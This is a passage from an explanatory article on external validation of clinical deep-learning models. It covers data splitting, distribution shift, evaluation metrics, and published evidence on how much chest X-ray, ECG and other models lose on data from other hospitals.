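# External validation of deep-learning models on unseen clinical datasets: measuring distribution shift and unequal losses across classes

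## What does it mean to validate a clinical model externally?

A clinical prediction model uses a patient's hospital data, such as a scan, tissue slide, heart trace or set of blood results, to estimate the probability that the patient has or will develop a disease. A deep-learning model does this with a neural network, whose weights are learned from past patients with known diagnoses. Those patients usually come from one hospital or a few. External validation tests the finished model on data from a hospital, country, device or period that was not used to build it. Performance often falls in such a test, and it can fall much further for one disease than for another.

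Winkler, Zsidai and colleagues (2025) use a fictitious case in *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* to explain why external validation is needed. A private clinic that treats mostly young, healthy people trains a model on its own records to predict infection around an artificial knee joint and recommend whether to treat it. The model is highly accurate there, so the developers offer it to other institutions, and a public hospital adopts it. Many of the hospital's patients have other serious illnesses, and the clinic's records contained few people like them. The model may now recommend antibiotics for patients who do not need them, which can cause allergic reactions and, over time, resistant bacteria. The model's weights have not changed since it performed well at the clinic, so further testing on the clinic's own patients would probably not have revealed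 the problem.

### What a split of one hospital's data can test

A large network can overfit, meaning that it fits accidental details of the patients it trained on, so a good score on those patients is weak evidence that it will work on others. The standard remedy is to split the data into three sets, whose roles Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019) describe in *Causality matters in medical imaging*. Developers fit the model's weights on the training set. They use the validation set to monitor learning, guard against overfitting, decide when to stop training, and choose the threshold, which is the score above which the model reports a finding. They don't use the test set until training is over. Together the three sets make up the development data.

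Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Model validation in machine learning*, calculate how much choosing a model by its test score can inflate that score. In their example, developers score fifty models on the same 200 test patients and keep the best. Each model has a true accuracy of 86%, but if the fifty scores are independent, the highest is expected to be 91.2%. The extra five points are luck. Once developers have used a test set to choose a model, they need new patients for an unbiased estimate of its accuracy.

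"Validation" often means the tuning set in machine learning and the test of the finished model in medicine. *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024), a reporting checklist for prediction models, avoids the ambiguity by using the term "evaluation data". In the medical sense, internal validation tests the model on held-out development data, and external validation tests it on data from outside the development dataset.

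Suppose the clinic has 10,000 records and a random fifth of them become the test set. Every test patient comes from the same surgeons, laboratory and referral habits as the training patients. The two parts differ in time and place only by chance, which *Prognosis Research Strategy (PROGRESS) 3* counts as a methodological weakness. Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024) go further in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* and say that calling the two parts independent is a misnomer. A random split does detect overfitting, because a model that has memorised its training patients will score worse on the others. But if the model relies on a pattern that holds throughout the clinic but nowhere else, the test patients share that pattern and the score stays high.

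Pooling data from several hospitals and splitting it at random does not test how a model will perform at a new hospital. Baygin and colleagues illustrate this with an invented example of three centres that use different devices and contribute 200 examinations each. When patients from all three centres appear in both the training and test sets, accuracy is 93.0%. When the model is trained on two centres and tested on the third, accuracy is 89.0%, 80.0% or 61.0%, depending on which centre is held out. The same problem arises when one person contributes several records. In another of their invented examples, a model reads scans of both eyes from 200 patients. Accuracy is 95.0% when a patient's two eyes can be split between the training and test sets, and 81.5% when they are kept together. Their rule is that the unit held out must match whatever will be new when the model is used, whether that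 is an eye, a patient or a hospital.

### Internal, temporal, geographic and independent validation

Random splitting is only one form of internal validation. In cross-validation, developers divide the data into, for example, ten parts, train on nine, test on the tenth, and repeat until they have tested on every part. In bootstrapping, they draw patients at random with replacement, rebuild the model on each draw, and measure how much better it scores on that draw than on the original data. They then subtract the average gap from the original model's score. Collins and colleagues prefer these methods to a single split because every patient contributes to the model. They acknowledge that rebuilding a deep network hundreds of times may take too much computation, in which case a single split may be necessary and both parts should be very large. Developers with data from many hospitals can also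 rotate by hospital, as in the three-centre example, which is called internal-external cross-validation.

Temporal validation uses patients from the same hospital in a different period, usually a later one. Geographic validation uses patients from other hospitals or countries. *Methodological standards for the development and evaluation of clinical prediction rules* adds domain validation, which deliberately changes the setting or the kind of patient, for instance from adults to children. The more the new patients differ from those used to develop the model, the stronger the test of whether it generalises. Temporal validation tends to be the weakest test, since the building, the staff and much of the equipment may be unchanged.

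External validations differ in who does the testing as well as in where the patients come from. In a fully independent validation, a team that did not build the model evaluates the published version on its own patients. The model's weights, preprocessing and thresholds should be fixed before anyone opens the external data. A developer can carry out a good geographic validation, but Collins and colleagues suspect that developers are less likely to publish a poor result, and that journals have little interest in such studies anyway. Papers also use the terms "internal" and "external" loosely. *Preoperative Prediction of Difficult Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy*, a review of models that predict which gallbladder operations will be difficult, classes a random split of pooled multicentre data as internal, however many hospitals took part.

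Some journals refuse to publish a new model without an external validation. Collins and colleagues think this demand is misinformed because it encourages token tests on whatever small dataset is available. If the development data are large and represent the patients for whom the model is meant, they see no urgent need for external validation. Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023) share the objection in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, and add that a single external study covers only one place and time. Even good results from dozens of hospitals would not guarantee that the model performs well at the next one.

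The meaning of a poor external result depends on where the model will be used. Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking external validation for the target population*, point out that failures on patients unlike the private clinic's own may matter little if the knee model will only serve that clinic, but those patients are the target if the public hospital plans to use it. They also warn that a single summary score mixes the model's quality with the difference between the populations. Separating the two requires a way to describe that difference.

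### Distribution shift

Let X stand for the input (the scan or record) and Y for the label (the diagnosis). The joint distribution P(X,Y) describes how often each combination of input and label occurs among a hospital's patients. Distribution shift is any difference in P(X,Y) between the development data and the external data. It is a property of the two datasets, and it may or may not worsen a given model's performance.

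Nobody can write down P(X,Y) for something as complicated as a scan, so researchers split it into factors that they can reason about. As *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) sets out, two ways of doing so are equally correct:

P(X,Y) = P(X) P(Y|X)

P(X,Y) = P(Y) P(X|Y)

In the upper line, P(X) describes which inputs turn up at the hospital, and P(Y|X), which a diagnostic model is designed to estimate, is the probability of each diagnosis given a particular input. In the lower line, P(Y) is how common each diagnosis is, and P(X|Y) describes what the inputs look like among patients with that diagnosis.

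Changing one term in one line can change both terms in the other. Suppose X is a single blood marker that is raised in 80% of infected patients and 10% of uninfected ones, at both the clinic and the public hospital, so P(X|Y) is the same in both places. Suppose also that 2% of the clinic's patients and 10% of the hospital's are infected, so only P(Y) differs. Per 1,000 patients, the clinic sees 16 infected and 98 uninfected people with a raised marker, so the probability of infection given a raised marker is 16/114, or 0.14. The hospital sees 80 infected and 90 uninfected people with a raised marker, so the probability there is 80/170, or 0.47. Both P(X) and P(Y|X) have therefore changed. A model that had correctly learned 0.14 at the clinic would greatly underestimate the probability of infection in hospital patients with a raised marker.

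Castro and colleagues argue that the direction of cause should decide whether to split the joint distribution of images X and labels Y into P(Y)P(X|Y) or P(X)P(Y|X). A tumour causes its appearance on a scan, so for a diagnosis confirmed by biopsy it is natural to ask whether P(Y) or P(X|Y) has changed. When a radiologist outlines a tumour by eye, the image causes the label, so it is more natural to ask about P(X) and P(Y|X). Prevalence shift is a change in how common the classes are, annotation shift is a change in how people assign labels, and acquisition shift is a change in how machines record the input.

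### The metrics, from one table

Suppose the frozen knee model separates infected from uninfected patients exactly as well as that blood marker, and the public hospital tests it on 1,000 patients, 100 of them infected.

| | Model flags | Model clears | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infected | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Not infected | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| Total | 170 | 830 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity, or recall, is the share of ill patients whom the model flags: 80/100 = 0.80. Specificity is the share of patients without the disease whom it clears: 810/900 = 0.90. Precision, which doctors call positive predictive value, is the share of flagged patients who are ill: 80/170 = 0.47. Accuracy is the share of all patients whom the model places correctly: 890/1,000 = 0.89. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and sensitivity:

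F1 = 2 × 0.47 × 0.80 / (0.47 + 0.80) = 0.59

Sensitivity and specificity each use one row of the table, so they do not depend directly on how many patients fall in the other row. Precision uses a column, which mixes the two groups, so it changes with prevalence, as the blood marker showed. Accuracy can be misleading when a disease is uncommon. A model that labelled all 1,000 patients as uninfected would miss every infection but still reach an accuracy of 0.90, one percentage point above the model in the table.

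F1 avoids that, but Van Calster, Collins and colleagues still advise against it in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024). F1 leaves out the 810 patients the model correctly cleared, has no clear interpretation, and changes depending on which group counts as positive. In the table, swapping the groups raises F1 from 0.59 to 0.94.

All of these figures were calculated at one threshold. Lowering it catches more infections but raises more false alarms, and Van Calster and colleagues argue that the choice should depend on the medical consequences. Acting at a predicted risk of 10% means accepting up to nine unnecessary treatments for each necessary one. Net benefit accounts for this trade-off. It is the share of patients who are true positives minus the share who are false positives, with each false positive weighted by t/(1−t), where t is the threshold.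 If the table came from a threshold of 10%, net benefit would be 0.08 − 0.09/9 = 0.07. Treating nobody gives a net benefit of zero, and treating everybody also gives zero at this prevalence.

Other metrics look across all thresholds. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a random ill patient scores higher than a random patient without the disease. The hospital's 100 infected and 900 uninfected patients form 90,000 such pairs, and AUROC is the fraction that the model puts in the right order (0.5 for guessing, 1 for perfect ranking). AUPRC is the area under the curve that plots precision against sensitivity. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, express both in the same terms. Let t be the score of a randomly chosen ill patient, FPR(t) the share of patients without the disease who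 score above t, and E the average over ill patients. Then:

AUROC = 1 − E[FPR(t)]

AUPRC = 1 − P(Y=0) × E[FPR(t) / P(score > t)]

Only the AUPRC formula includes prevalence, directly through P(Y=0) and indirectly through the share of all patients who score above t. For a model that guesses, the fraction inside the brackets is 1, so AUPRC equals the prevalence, which is 0.10 at the public hospital and 0.02 at the clinic. AUPRC values from hospitals with different prevalence therefore can't be compared directly. McDermott and colleagues argue that rarity is not a reason to use AUPRC, though many researchers recommend it whenever the disease is rare. Because of the weighting in its formula, AUPRC gives more weight to correcting errors among the highest-scoring patients, which suits some uses and not others, whatever the prevalence.

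Calibration is the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. Among patients with a predicted risk of 20%, for example, about 20% should turn out to be ill. AUROC does not measure this. Van Calster and colleagues give the example of a model whose outputs are all divided by 100. The order of the patients is unchanged and so is AUROC, but a patient at 60% risk now appears to be at 0.6%, and nobody would treat them. Predictions can also match the observed frequency without separating ill patients from healthy ones. Assigning every patient at the public hospital a risk of 10% does this, and gives an AUROC of 0.5. The usual check of calibration is a plot of observed against predicted risk, often with two summary numbers that should ideally be 1: the ratio of observed to expected cases, and the calibration slope, which drops below 1 when predictions are too extreme.

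### Several diagnoses at once

Many clinical models choose among several diagnoses. In a single-label task each case has exactly one right answer, as when a skin lesion is either a melanoma or one of several harmless growths. In a multi-label task several answers can be true together: a chest X-ray may show both fluid and an enlarged heart, and the model gives a separate probability for each finding. Either way, every class gets its own table like the one above, with that class against everything else. (Some models return a set of possible diagnoses. For these the counterpart of sensitivity is class coverage, the share of a class's cases whose true label is in the set.)

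The tables are commonly merged in two ways. A macro average computes the metric for each class and takes the unweighted mean, so a class with 20 patients counts as much as one with 5,000. A micro average adds up the counts from all classes before computing the metric, so large classes dominate. In a single-label task where the model gives one answer per patient, each error is both a false negative for the true class and a false positive for the predicted class, so micro precision, recall and F1 all equal accuracy. These metrics need not be equal in multi-label tasks, because a model can miss a finding without reporting a false one.

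Baygin and colleagues work through a single-label example with 100 patients. The model correctly classifies 45 of 50 patients in class A, 25 of 30 in class B and 10 of 20 in class C. Accuracy, which equals micro F1 here, is 80% even though the model misses half of class C. Macro recall is lower, at 74.4%, but does not show which class is responsible. The model rarely predicts class C but is usually right when it does, so precision for class C is 83.3%, the same as for class A, and does not reveal the problem either.

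The more classes there are, the harder it is to detect a failing one from an overall score, even a macro average. For example, a dataset might have 1,000 patients in 20 classes, with only 10 patients in the rarest. If the model goes from recognising eight of those ten to recognising four, accuracy falls by 0.4 percentage points and macro recall by 2. Four extra correct answers in a common class would cancel the fall in accuracy. For this reason, *Metrics reloaded* (2022), a set of recommendations for validating image analysis, advises computing metrics for each class in addition to any overall score.

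## How is a model tested on another hospital's data, and how much does it usually lose?

A public hospital that is considering the private clinic's knee model can test it on old records, because it already knows which of those patients had an infection. Running the model is quick. Most of the work is preparing the two datasets so that the results can be compared fairly, and a mistake in that preparation can hide a real drop in performance or create a false one.

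### The steps of an external test

The developers first freeze the model. Its thresholds are the easiest part to adjust afterwards, and a threshold that works well at one hospital may work poorly at another. *On the limits of cross-domain generalization in automated X-ray prediction* (Cohen, Hashir and colleagues, 2020) gives an example using chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and from Spain. If a model's best threshold is 0.5 on the NIH images and 0.8 on the Spanish ones, a score of 0.79 should count as positive at the NIH but negative in Spain. In their experiments, Cohen and colleagues recomputed the best threshold on each test set to rule out bad thresholds as a cause of error. Their results therefore show how well a model could do after someone has adjusted it with local diagnoses. To find out how the model will do on arrival, a hospital has to keep the original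 thresholds.

The next step is to translate one hospital's labels into the other's. Leinonen, Wong and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical investigation of multi-source cross-validation in clinical ECG classification*, did this for heart traces (ECGs) because four of their sources used the SNOMED CT vocabulary and a hospital in Shandong used the American Heart Association's. They worked with two cardiologists to write a mapping that merged "prolonged PR interval" into first-degree heart block and combined three kinds of atrial fibrillation into one. The American Heart Association's labels do not indicate whether an abnormal trace has a normal (sinus) rhythm, so the team trained a small model on the other sources to guess this label from the trace's other diagnoses. If a network disagrees with one of these guesses, the test counts an error even though the network may be right.

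Without a mapping between the datasets' labels, every difference in definition looks like a model failure. Even a careful mapping can change what a class means. Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, followed a radiologist's advice and used "lung cancer" for images that two datasets label "lung lesion" and two others label "mass" or "nodule", although some lesions, masses and nodules are harmless. They left out vague labels such as "infiltration". Testers should settle the mapping before they see any results, or they may favour one that raises the model's scores.

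Researchers also have to remove patients who appear in both datasets. This is hard because research groups repackage and extend public datasets under new names. Leinonen and colleagues merged several databases that shared an origin, so that none of them could be used as an external test for another. They found 132 traces with duplicate recordings in the Shandong data, but the other four sources had no patient identifiers and couldn't be checked the same way. Overlap can greatly inflate a score. Pinto Neto and Pinho's (2026) review of models for Parkinson's disease, *Machine Learning for Parkinson’s Disease Biomarkers*, describes a study of brain scans that compared two ways of splitting the same data. Accuracy was near 100% when slices from one person's scan could fall on both sides of the split, but about 67% when each person stayed on one side.

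Then the hospital runs the model once. Rafferty and Rajan's results show why the number of attempts matters. They trained seven network architectures on X-rays from Stanford and tested them on X-rays from Spain, where AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.88. The architecture with the best Stanford score, 0.85, reached 0.77 in Spain. A developer who looked at the Spanish results before choosing could report 0.88 from a different architecture, and the model would seem to improve when it travels. The Spanish images would then have served as a tuning set. (If the first run exposes a plain bug, such as images loaded upside down, a second run is reasonable, but the report should include both.)

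Finally, the testers report the model's performance on each class with a confidence interval, because a macro average shows neither how few images a class has nor how the model did on them. After preprocessing, Rafferty and Rajan's Spanish dataset contained 20,817 images, of which 48 showed pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. A tenth of the data went into the test set, so it held about five pneumothorax images. A model that finds four of five has a sensitivity of 0.80, with a 95% interval from roughly 0.38 to 0.96.

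### Leaving one hospital out

Developers who have data from several hospitals can estimate how their final model will perform at a new one. They leave out each hospital in turn, train a model on the others, and test it on the one left out. The average of these scores is their estimate for the final model, which they train on all the data.

Leinonen and colleagues tested how accurate such estimates are. They used 103,438 ECGs from five sources, three in China, one in the United States and one mainly in Germany, labelled for 16 diagnoses and sinus rhythm. They held out one source and made two estimates from the other four. The first used ordinary cross-validation, which pools the ECGs and divides them randomly into four parts. The second left out one of the four sources at a time. They then trained a final model on all four sources, scored it on the held-out source, and subtracted that score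 from each estimate. They did this five times, holding out a different source each time.

The table gives the results for macro-averaged AUROC. A positive mean error means that, on average, the model performed worse on the other hospital's data than estimated. The root-mean-square error also includes the scatter around the mean, so it measures how far off a single estimate tends to be.

| Model | Mean error, random parts | Mean error, one source out | Root-mean-square error, random parts | Root-mean-square error, one source out |
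|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual network | 0.112 | −0.006 | 0.159 | 0.137 |
| Transformer | 0.040 | −0.030 | 0.048 | 0.045 |
| Logistic regression | 0.047 | 0.001 | 0.062 | 0.045 |
| XGBoost (decision trees) | 0.068 | 0.004 | 0.076 | 0.026 |

Random splitting overestimated performance for all four kinds of model, and leaving out a source removed nearly all of that bias. For the two neural networks, however, the typical error of the estimates hardly shrank, because the estimates varied more when each of the four scores depended on one particular hospital. The residual network's estimates were right on average, but a single estimate could still be wrong by more than 0.1 for the next hospital. This variation was calculated from only five errors per model. The three Chinese sources also supplied over 70% of the traces, so a test on one of them was never a test on an unfamiliar country.

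Random splitting also gave nearly the same estimate whichever source the team had set aside, and results varied little between the four parts. This consistency shows only that random parts of one pool resemble each other.

The transformer's estimate is slightly pessimistic because each validation round trains on three sources while the final model trains on four, and a model trained on more varied data usually does better. With only two or three hospitals, the estimate could be much too pessimistic. Leinonen and colleagues still prefer an estimate that is too low to one that is too high. They recommend ordinary cross-validation when the same hospitals will build and use the model.

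Many developers have data from only one hospital, and the team simulated this too. They ran five-fold cross-validation within each source and compared the results with the model's scores on the other four sources. Cross-validation overestimated the AUROC on average in 39 of 40 comparisons, which covered five sources, four kinds of model and two ways of averaging AUROC. For the residual network's macro AUROC, the mean overestimate ranged from 0.013 for the American source to 0.071 for Shandong.

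Adding more hospitals to the training data can make a model seem to generalize better than it does. Cohen and colleagues trained a model on all their chest X-ray datasets together, and it outperformed almost every model trained on a single dataset. They attribute this to the model having trained on images from the test hospital, and they checked by withholding each test dataset from training in turn.

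### How much published models lose

Yu, Mohajer and Eng (2022) collected 83 radiology studies, published between 2015 and early 2021, for *External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis*. The studies reported both internal and external results for 86 algorithms, 70 of which did worse on the external data. Forty-two, just under half, lost at least 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, and 21 lost at least 0.10. The median loss was therefore below 0.05, though probably not far below.

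Yu and colleagues looked for study characteristics associated with a larger or smaller loss and found none, so a developer can't estimate the expected loss from the kind of study. A real influence could still have been hard to detect, because the 86 algorithms dealt with different diseases, body parts and kinds of scan, and used different metrics.

The RAISE review by Kelly, Judge and colleagues (2022), in *Radiology artificial intelligence*, found losses of a similar size. It examined 535 deep-learning studies from 2015 to 2019, of which 77 allowed a direct comparison of internal and external results. Performance fell by 6% on average, and individual results ranged from a gain of 4% to a loss of 44%. Sixty of the 77 studies reported a fall of 10% or less, and the other 17 (22%) reported a larger one. That share is close to the 24% of Yu and colleagues' algorithms that lost at least 0.10.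 The two reviews cover overlapping years and probably share many studies, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent reviews would be.

Results vary more in 2026 reviews of single diseases. Pinto Neto and Pinho assessed 264 studies of Parkinson's disease, and only 20 had tested a model on an independent dataset. Ten of those reported internal and external results that could be compared directly. Performance on the external data was lower in eight and higher in two. Among the six that used accuracy, the change ranged from a loss of 29 percentage points, for a brain-scan model, to a gain of 1.8. AUROC fell by about 0.1 to 0.2 in the three studies that used it. One of the two gains was from 99.7% to 99.9%, for a model that reads electrical recordings of the brain. Pinto Neto and Pinho warn against treating the ten studies as an estimate of the usual loss, because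 there are so few and their researchers chose to report both results.

For lupus, an autoimmune disease, pooled results differ little between internal and external validation, but a model's performance at a new hospital could vary widely. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic Performance of Machine Learning for Systemic Lupus Erythematosus*, pooled 20 studies that had only internal validation and found a sensitivity of 0.92 and a specificity of 0.94. In nine other studies with external validation, the figures were 0.90 and 0.92. Because the two groups of studies tested different models, the gap of 0.02 does not measure what any one model lost. Wang and colleagues call the two groups significantly different, but the 95% confidence interval for external sensitivity (0.77 to 0.96) contains the whole internal interval (0.89 to 0.94). The prediction interval is more useful to a hospital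 because it estimates the range in which the result of a new, similar study would fall. For external sensitivity it runs from 0.32 to 0.99, and a model at the low end would miss about two thirds of the patients with lupus.

*Imaging-Based AI for Predicting Pathological Complete Response in Esophageal Cancer* covers models that predict whether treatment before surgery has destroyed the whole tumour. Pooled sensitivity was 0.77 in internal validation and 0.73 in external validation, again with overlapping intervals. Between 2019 and 2026, internal AUROC values gradually rose while external ones gradually fell. Newer models may fit their own data more closely, or newer external tests may be harder, but we can't tell which from the trend alone.

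Some models lose little or no performance on external data. *Imaging-based machine learning for the diagnosis and prognosis of uveal melanoma*, a review of models for a cancer of the eye, includes three studies with external results. AUROC went from 0.864 internally to 0.931 externally in the first, from 0.885 to 0.880 in the second, and from 0.849 to 0.861 in the third. Only the first model was a deep-learning model reading images from an entirely separate group of patients, and the review suggests that its gain may come from a difference in how often suspicious growths turned cancerous in the two groups. The third model ranked patients as well as before, but its predicted probabilities no longer matched the outcomes well. Yu and colleagues advise caution when an external score beats the internal one, because leaked data or an unrepresentative set of patients can produce this result.

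### Seven architectures on four chest X-ray datasets

Rafferty and Rajan's results are much worse than these reviews suggest. They used four public datasets: MIMIC-CXR from a hospital in Boston, CheXpert from Stanford, ChestX-ray14 from the NIH, and PadChest from Spain. They kept only X-rays taken from back to front, because beam direction is a known source of differences, and six labels: no finding, pneumonia, pneumothorax, enlarged heart, lung cancer and fluid around the lungs. They discarded many images from the common classes to reduce the imbalance between classes. This left between 14,180 and 35,892 images per dataset, which they split by patient into 80% for training, 10% for validation and 10% for testing.

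On each dataset they trained seven convolutional networks: ResNet50, ResNet101, ResNeXt101, DenseNet161, EfficientNetV2-S and two sizes of ConvNeXt. For each label they chose the threshold with the best F1 on the validation images, then applied the model and its thresholds unchanged to all four test sets. This gave 28 internal and 84 external results. The table below shows macro AUROC averaged over the seven architectures, with the internal results on the diagonal.

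| Trained on | Tested on MIMIC-CXR | Tested on CheXpert | Tested on ChestX-ray14 | Tested on PadChest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | 0.86 | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| CheXpert | 0.63 | 0.81 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| ChestX-ray14 | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| PadChest | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.81 | 0.94 |

The overall average AUROC fell from 0.88 internally to 0.63 externally. Several networks did about as well as guessing on external data. For example, five of the seven trained on MIMIC-CXR scored between 0.498 and 0.516 on CheXpert. Average AUPRC fell further, from 0.65 to 0.28. Guessing would give an AUPRC of about 0.17, the average prevalence when each image belongs to one of six classes.

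F1 fell from 0.74 to about 0.3, and the fixed thresholds explain much of the drop. Most models tested on another hospital's data flagged nearly everything. ResNet50, trained on ChestX-ray14 and tested on MIMIC-CXR, had a sensitivity of 0.999, a specificity of 0.001 and an F1 of 0.286. The paper's text swaps the sensitivity and specificity. A program that reported all six labels on every MIMIC-CXR image would have an F1 of about 0.26.

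A model could still rank patients well on another hospital's data but classify them poorly. ResNet101, trained on CheXpert, had an AUROC of 0.82 on CheXpert and 0.88 on PadChest, yet its F1 dropped from 0.68 to 0.31. Part of that drop may reflect a difference in prevalence, which also affects F1. But its specificity on PadChest was only 0.10, meaning it wrongly flagged nine out of ten patients who didn't have the condition. New thresholds, chosen using some local diagnoses, might have fixed this. They could not have helped the networks with an AUROC of 0.50, which ranked patients no better than chance.

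Rafferty and Rajan conclude that the pair of training and test datasets matters more than the architecture. Some pairs support this. For example, all seven networks trained on PadChest scored between 0.81 and 0.83 on ChestX-ray14. But the seven trained on MIMIC-CXR ranged from 0.49 to 0.86 on PadChest, which is as wide as the gap between the best and worst pairs in the table.

They also trained a DenseNet161 to identify which dataset an image came from, a task where guessing would be right a quarter of the time. Its average F1 was 0.993, and it did noticeably worse only on CheXpert, where it identified 90% of the images correctly. Leinonen and colleagues ran a similar check on heart traces. Their network used the trace, age and sex to identify the source with 96.9% accuracy, while always choosing the largest source would have given 42.4%. Both results show that data contain recognisable signs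 of the site they came from, but not that the diagnostic models used those signs as a shortcut.

### Earlier results from the same datasets

Pooch, Ballester and Barros (2019), in *Can we trust deep learning based diagnosis?*, had already trained a DenseNet121 network on each of these four datasets and tested it on the other three, using eight labels. Their average AUROC was 0.82 internally and 0.76 externally, a loss of 0.06, compared with 0.25 in Rafferty and Rajan's figures. When trained on MIMIC-CXR and tested on CheXpert, Pooch and colleagues' model scored 0.76, while the seven newer models averaged 0.52. That near-chance average is surprising, because the same software labelled both datasets and Pooch and colleagues found that the two had similar distributions of pixel brightness.

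The two studies differ in their labels and in which frontal views they kept, but the amount of training data may matter more. Pooch and colleagues trained on about 134,000 frontal CheXpert images (70% of about 191,000). Rafferty and Rajan had about 11,000 left to train on after thinning out the common classes with one-sided selection, which tends to remove images that are redundant or close to another class. They did this before splitting the data, so it thinned the test sets as well. If it removed ambiguous cases, it made the internal tests easier, which could explain why their internal scores are higher than Pooch and colleagues' despite much less training data. It also changed how common each class was, so neither the internal nor the external scores reflect performance on the mix of patients a hospital would see.

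A preprocessing error could also produce chance-level results. If two datasets store brightness on different scales and nobody converts them, the network receives images unlike those it was trained on. Cohen and colleagues rescaled every image to the same range to avoid this. Rafferty and Rajan's comparison of architectures cannot rule out such an error, because all seven networks would have received the same mismatched images.

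They also trained each network only once, from a single random seed, the number that sets its starting weights and the order of its training images. Cohen and colleagues measured how closely models agree when only the seed differs. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the models reached 0.75 to 0.86, even on familiar data. So when one network scores 0.49 on PadChest and a closely related one scores 0.86, the cause may be the architecture or the random seed. Training each network with several seeds would distinguish between the two.

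Other studies mostly place the loss between these extremes. *Deep Mining External Imperfect Data for Chest X-ray Disease Screening* (2020) reports a loss of at least 11 points of AUROC from CheXpert to the NIH images. *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs* (2020) reports that AUROC for pneumonia fell from 0.791 on CheXpert to 0.703 on MIMIC-CXR. Pooch and colleagues' model fell from 0.762 to 0.691 for the same disease and datasets. *CheXternal* (2021) compared eight models trained on CheXpert with radiologists on 420 NIH X-rays, and none of the models did significantly worse. With that few images, though, the test could miss a model that was somewhat worse.

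From these results, total collapse seems to come from one way of building the models, and a loss of roughly 0.05 to 0.10 seems more typical for chest X-rays. Rafferty and Rajan's study is still a useful warning, because a hospital that bought one of their models could not have seen the problem in the model's internal score.

An average over labels also hides how much the loss varies between them. When Pooch and colleagues tested their ChestX-ray14 model on CheXpert, its AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.77 for "no finding", from 0.76 to 0.60 for pneumonia, and from 0.89 to 0.71 for oedema (fluid in the lungs). Cohen and colleagues, who used more datasets, listed oedema among the three findings that transferred best, along with an enlarged heart and fluid around the lungs. Evidently, a finding that transfers well between most hospitals can still transfer poorly between two particular ones.

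### Why the reported losses may be too small or too large

Collins and colleagues suspect that poor external results tend to go unpublished. Kelly and colleagues offer some support for this, pointing out that a large share of the published models did well on both internal and external data. This evidence is not conclusive, since models that truly transfer well would produce the same results. But if failures do go unpublished, the average loss across all models, published or not, is larger than 6%.

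Inflated internal scores have the opposite effect, making the loss look larger. When developers pick the best of many models by its score on one test set, part of that score is luck. In the earlier invented example of fifty equally good models, luck added about five points of accuracy. If the developers then test the winner at a hospital whose patients are exactly like their own, its score will tend to drop by those five points without any distribution shift. That drop is nearly as large as the average loss in RAISE. Pinto Neto and Pinho found signs of such inflation in the Parkinson's literature. Smaller studies tended to report higher accuracy, and this tendency was clearest among studies that relied on cross-validation (a correlation of −0.38) and absent among those with a single held-out test set (−0.01).

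Label errors can also raise an internal score. Software extracted the MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert labels from radiologists' written reports, and it sometimes misreads a phrase like "no evidence of pneumonia" as pneumonia. Rafferty and Rajan asked two radiologists to review 120 images from each dataset, twenty per label. The radiologists agreed with between 49% and 59% of the labels overall, but with only 20% to 40% of those for pneumothorax. A model can learn to reproduce the software's systematic errors, which raises its internal score because the test labels contain the same kinds of errors. This no longer helps at a hospital that labels its images differently, so part of the drop in score occurs because the internal score overstated how well the model diagnosed disease.

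The measured loss depends on the baseline, even when the internal score is accurate. Pooch and colleagues' CheXpert model had a mean AUROC of 0.804 on CheXpert and 0.816 on PadChest. The model trained on PadChest scored 0.830 on the same PadChest images, so they were probably easier to classify, and the CheXpert model was 0.014 behind the local one despite its higher score. In the opposite direction, the PadChest model fell from 0.830 on PadChest to 0.676 on CheXpert, a loss of 0.154. CheXpert's own model scored only 0.804 there, so about 0.026 of that loss may reflect harder images or noisier labels, which would lower any model's score.

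## What differs between clinical datasets, and how does each difference cause errors?

The private clinic and the public hospital may differ in their equipment, their patients, how common infection is, who decides that a knee is infected, and which records end up in the dataset. Each of these changes a different part of P(X,Y), and correcting for one can make the errors from another worse.

To separate these causes, Castro and colleagues add a variable Z for the patient's real anatomy, which nobody observes directly. The image X is an imperfect recording of Z. When the disease causes the image, as with a tumour that a biopsy has confirmed, the chain runs from disease to anatomy to image:

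P(X,Y,Z) = P(Y) P(Z|Y) P(X|Z)

When the image causes the label, as when a radiologist outlines a tumour on a scan, the chain runs from anatomy to image to label:

P(X,Y,Z) = P(Z) P(X|Z) P(Y|X)

Which formula applies depends on whether editing the image before it was labelled could have changed the label. A biopsy result would have stayed the same, so the disease causes the image. A dermatologist who judges a mole "suspicious" from its photograph might have judged an edited photograph differently, so the image causes the label. Two datasets of the same moles can therefore need different formulas if their labels came from different sources. Labels from radiology reports are harder to classify, because the radiologist may have relied on blood tests as well as the image.

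### Acquisition

A different scanner, stain or file format changes P(X|Z), the distribution of images X given the tissue Z, so the same tissue produces a different image. This can happen whether the label is a cause or an effect of the image.

Many pathology models now start with a foundation model, a large network pretrained on huge numbers of unlabelled slide images. This network turns each small patch of a slide into a list of numbers, called features, and a hospital trains a simple classifier on those features to recognise a disease. If a new scanner shifts the colours, the features shift too. The classifier can then label a patch of tumour as normal because its shifted features resemble those of normal tissue in the training data.

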